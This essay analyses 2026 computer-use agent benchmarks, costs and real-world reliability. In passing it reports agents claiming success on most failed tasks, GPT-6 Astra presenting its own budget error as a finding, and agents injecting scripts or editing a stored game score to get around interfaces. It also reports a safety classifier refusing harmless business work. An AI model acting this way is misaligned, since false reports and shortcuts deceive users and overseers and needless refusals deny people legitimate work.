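When OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of its long office tasks. By the end of the year, the top score on the benchmark's leaderboard was 44.33%. Agents that work through APIs improved just as quickly. But all these tests run on replicas or simulations that the testers control, so they measure how well agents do office work, and only indirectly how well agents handle other people's software.

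### Short desktop tasks

The original OSWorld, whose tasks are mostly short, no longer separates the best agents well. In September, Aggarwal and colleagues measured scores of about 91% for GPT-6 Astra on 50 of the tasks, counting partial credit. OpenAI's results table for that model and Anthropic's November table for Claude Fable 5.2 no longer include the original benchmark. Broken tasks and faulty checks could account for a good part of the remaining failures.

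### Long workflows in replicas

These are some of the best results on the leaderboard of *OSWORLD 2.0*, which allows 500 steps per task. Each agent could send several actions at once.

| Model | Tasks fully completed (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33 | 77.67 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25 | 69.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34 | 62.72 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.85 | 62.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, the best in June | 20.6 | 54.8 |

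The top score, 44.33% for Opus 5, probably leaves out some of the 108 tasks. One run of each task can't produce that figure, because 47 completions would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%, but 43 completions out of 97 would. If 11 tasks are missing and Opus 5 had failed them all, its score would be 39.8%. The leaderboard also lists a second result for Opus 5 at the same reasoning setting, 31.43%, without explaining the difference. With about 100 tasks, the 95% interval around 44.33% runs from roughly 35% to 54%, which is too wide to establish that Opus 5 is better than Muse Spark.

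Even the lowest of these figures for Opus 5 is well above June's best. Much of that performance depends on how long the model is allowed to reason. At its lowest reasoning setting, Opus 5 scored 22.32% and 18.81%. The step limit also affects scores, at least for agents that send one action at a time. Claude Opus 4.7, sending single actions, completed 13.9% of tasks with a limit of 500 steps and 4.6% with a limit of 150. GPT-5.5, which could send several actions at once, completed 13% with either limit.

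The leaderboard has no entries yet for the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, gives results for OSWorld 2.1, but only as partial scores on the tasks that need no internet access:

| Model | Partial score, OSWorld 2.1 offline (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5 |
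| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5 |

Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3% could reflect quite different completion rates. Completed tasks count as 100%, so Opus 5's unfinished tasks on the older version must have averaged about 60% to produce its overall score of 77.67%. If Fable 5.2's unfinished tasks also averaged 60%, it completed about 73% of tasks. If they averaged 80%, it completed fewer than 47%. The higher average is quite possible, because agents have been getting further on tasks they don't finish, up from an average of only 43% for June's best agent.

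Results from different versions of OSWorld are also hard to compare. In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, seven points below Anthropic's figure for the same model on OSWorld 2.1. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5.1 out of its comparison because Anthropic had used modified tasks and grading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids some of these problems by charting only the public leaderboard's full-completion results at 500 steps.

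Cost has fallen faster than the failure rate. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $25.50 per attempt and completed 13% of tasks, or about $196 per completed task. Aggarwal and colleagues paid $7.39 per attempt with GPT-6 Astra, and Zhou and colleagues measured a 46.3% completion rate for that model, which together give about $16 per completed task. That is a twelvefold difference. The two GPT-6 Astra figures come from different harnesses and task selections, so the true ratio could easily be half or double that, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an accident. The $16 does not include the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

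Agents' Last Exam is another set of long professional workflows with outcomes that testers can verify. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives its best result in July as 26.2%. OpenAI's September table lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% and Opus 5 at 55.5%. Snorkel AI, which hosts the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, lists results for the newer version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 47.5%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. Because the benchmark changed between the two Astra results, the drop from 59.3% to 47.5% is not evidence that the newer model is worse.

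### Cross-application work through APIs

AutomationBench gives the clearest picture of the pace, because most of the leading models have a binary completion score on it.

| Model | AutomationBench (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4 | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 | OpenAI, September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | OpenAI, September |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with Opus 5 as fallback | 31.4 | OpenAI, September |
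| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4 | OpenAI, September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5 | Anthropic, November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4 | Anthropic, November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9 | Anthropic, November |

Between September and November, the best model's failure rate fell by about a fifth, from 58.6% to 46.1%. Zapier, which maintains the benchmark and runs it on private tasks, says scores usually vary by about one percentage point between repeated evaluations. The differences in the middle of the table are therefore mostly real, but the one between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may be due to chance.

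Gemini 4 Neon, a more recent Google model, leads Zapier's results in three of the six business areas and ties for first in a fourth:

| Area | Best model | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.00 |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.00 |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65.00 |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 58.97 |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.00 |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.33 |

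A company that used the best model in each area would complete about 58% of the tasks. No single model can have done much better overall.

Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% with help from Claude Opus 5, which was needed on 260 of the 657 tasks (about 40%) because Fable 5.1's safety classifier kept refusing steps. Fable 5.2 ran with Anthropic's default fallbacks on every request. The tasks were harmless work in sales, support and finance, so developers have reason to check how often a model's provider will interrupt such work.

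The same agents score higher when they get credit for partly finished tasks. *AutomationBench-AA*, a separate evaluation by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures the share of each task's objectives that an agent meets without breaking a rule. Gemini 4 Neon scored 79.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 77.8%. If violations are ignored, Carbon met 94% of objectives. Carbon's scores on closely related tests therefore range from 53.9% to 94%. The lowest score is the relevant one for a company that won't have anyone finish the agent's work.

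The drop from 94% to 77.8% also shows how many of the remaining failures come from doing something forbidden rather than leaving something out. The models with the fewest violations were small, old ones such as Gemma 3 12B. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a low violation rate is a good sign only if the completion rate is high.

False reports make failures more harmful. In an analysis Zapier describes, agents reported success in 72% of their failures with Claude Opus, 84% with GPT-5.4 and 91% with Gemini. Those were earlier models, and newer ones may report more accurately. But if an agent completed 51% of tasks and wrongly reported success on 80% of the rest, it would report success on about 90% of all tasks, and only 57% of those reports would be true. A user who relied on the reports would hardly notice the failures until customers complained.

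### Live websites

The companies' tables contain much less about live websites. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find hard-to-locate facts online. Anthropic reports 82.1% for Fable 5.2 on a search test called WANDR, with relaxed scoring. Neither test requires the agent to book, buy or change anything. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra with an updated Codex harness finished Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure doesn't measure how often the agent succeeded.

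Older results on live sites are hard to use for estimating performance at the end of 2026, since the choice of judge alone changed GPT-5's WebVoyager score by almost 20 points. Agents also can't complete tasks on sites that block them, however high their benchmark scores are.

Judging by the newest published scores, an agent is more likely to succeed at the parts of the café's delivery job that use reliable APIs than at the parts that use the supplier's portal.

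### Compared with work in controlled environments

In software development, agents now handle much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

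OSWorld 2.0's workflows take a person a median of 1.6 hours, and Opus 5 completes fewer than half of them. Taken at face value, this result implies that agents can complete tasks about 17 times longer in software development than in office applications.

The factor of 17 is rough, because METR's longest horizon belongs to a newer model than Opus 5 and the human times behind it are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

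Control can't explain this gap, whatever its size, because XLANG Lab controls OSWorld 2.0 just as METR controls its own test environments. The gap must come from something else, such as the kind of work, the number of requirements in each task or the use of a screen.

Scores for one model on several tests point the same way. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic and Snorkel AI list these:

| Test | Work | Score (%) |
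|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Technical work at a command line | 65.8 |
| AutomationBench | Changes across simulated business applications | 51.4 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software that a maintainer would accept | 49.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Long professional workflows | 46.9 |

Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher on AutomationBench, which tests office work, than on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests coding. On SWE-bench CLI, a harder coding test that checks changes spanning several files, the highest score Snorkel AI lists is 16.6%. Results therefore vary more among coding benchmarks than between coding and office work. A score of about 50% mostly reflects how hard the designers made the test.

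An agent's success may depend more on whether a program can check the result than on what kind of software the agent uses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The article attributes these results to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on a task and works best where software can check the answer.

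Control over the software could affect agents indirectly through this kind of training. A developer can let an agent practise on a replica thousands of times and check the database after each attempt, which nobody can do on a supplier's live portal. If the replica differs from the portal, training could raise the agent's score on the replica more than its score on the portal. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the scores above.

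Isolating the effect of control would require running the same agent on the same tasks in a replica and in the live application, with the same time limit and grading. The comparisons in this section also change the tasks, their length and the grading. Without paired results for an application, a developer can say only that the replica score is probably too high by an unknown amount, because live software rarely makes tasks easier.

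### Epoch AI's own work

In an October round of tests, Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

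In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities, even though it had set the budget itself and could have raised it and started again. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The agents did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

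Epoch later tested six models, and none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short even though they ranked highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

The test covers one small research organisation, whose staff both wrote the standards and applied them. It is still useful evidence because Epoch had an ordinary reason to want the models to pass. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work.

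Anthropic's table includes a similar measure, the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, a much larger jump than on most tests of computer use. But a freelance project usually ends with a file that a client can look at, while the delivery agent's work ends with changes in four live systems.

### What companies see when they use agents

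Data from actual use suggest that agents can complete only much shorter tasks than METR's trend indicates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a commentary published in November, uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI work inside their own companies. A projection from benchmark scores put the frontier in September at tasks of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the commentary's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. These ratios imply that agents inside the two companies could complete tasks of only about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively, at a success rate of 80%.

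Much of that ratio comes from the projection. In November METR measured about the same number of hours, but at a 50% success rate, and horizons at 80% are shorter because the standard is higher. When Naam matched the projection to the models the companies were using, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. People may also give an agent the awkward parts of a job and keep the easy parts, or make requests that nobody could fulfil. Naam responds at length to the objection about impossible requests.

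A 33-fold gap is hard to explain away entirely. Real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks and depend on things people in the company know but haven't written down, which would also affect an agent moving deliveries. But OpenAI and Google own most of the systems their internal agents work in, so these figures are weak evidence of how agents perform in other companies' software. If anything, they suggest that the benchmark scores are optimistic even before accounting for the problems of third-party software.

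### Is computer use solved?

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Two months earlier, Steelman Labs had argued that agents were unreliable, slow and expensive, and that doing the work yourself was easier. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, since OpenAI sells the model and Steelman Labs is building a different kind of computer-use agent, with one component that plans and another that handles the mouse and keyboard.

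OpenAI bases its case for GPT-6 Astra on benchmark scores. Besides its results on long workflows, Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of grounding, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations of how long OSWorld 2.0 tasks take, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75.

Steelman Labs also began with scores, citing July's best results on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam, and called the use of larger models and more tokens a dead end. Within a few months the best reported results on both had roughly doubled, mostly because of newer models that still worked in a loop of observing and acting. The complaint about speed and cost is also weaker, since GPT-6 Astra now finishes a short desktop task about as fast as a person.

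Steelman Labs also argues, more convincingly, that agents often avoid the interface they are supposed to use because they lack the motor control and reaction time of an ordinary user. To book a hotel suite in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 injected a script to read the site's code, found an internal address for reservations and sent the booking there directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket in a similar way. In a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change the stored score instead of playing. On WebGames, a set of simple tasks that require motor control and quick reactions, people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do far worse.

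The claim that agents bypassed "most tasks" seems too strong, because the developers' own figures for bypassed interfaces and extracted data add up to less than half of the tasks. Newer agents also depend less on shortcuts than the argument implies. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nearly four-fifths as many tasks using only the screen as when it could also write programs.

Still, the shortcuts matter a great deal in software that belongs to someone else, because a real hotel's server might reject a booking made this way, skip a price check or flag the account as a bot. The 44% completion rate does not show how many successes depended on shortcuts. A benchmark could separately report the completion rate for runs that used only the routes a site offers its customers. Buyers would learn more from that figure about how agents perform in third-party software than from a few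 more points on the overall score.
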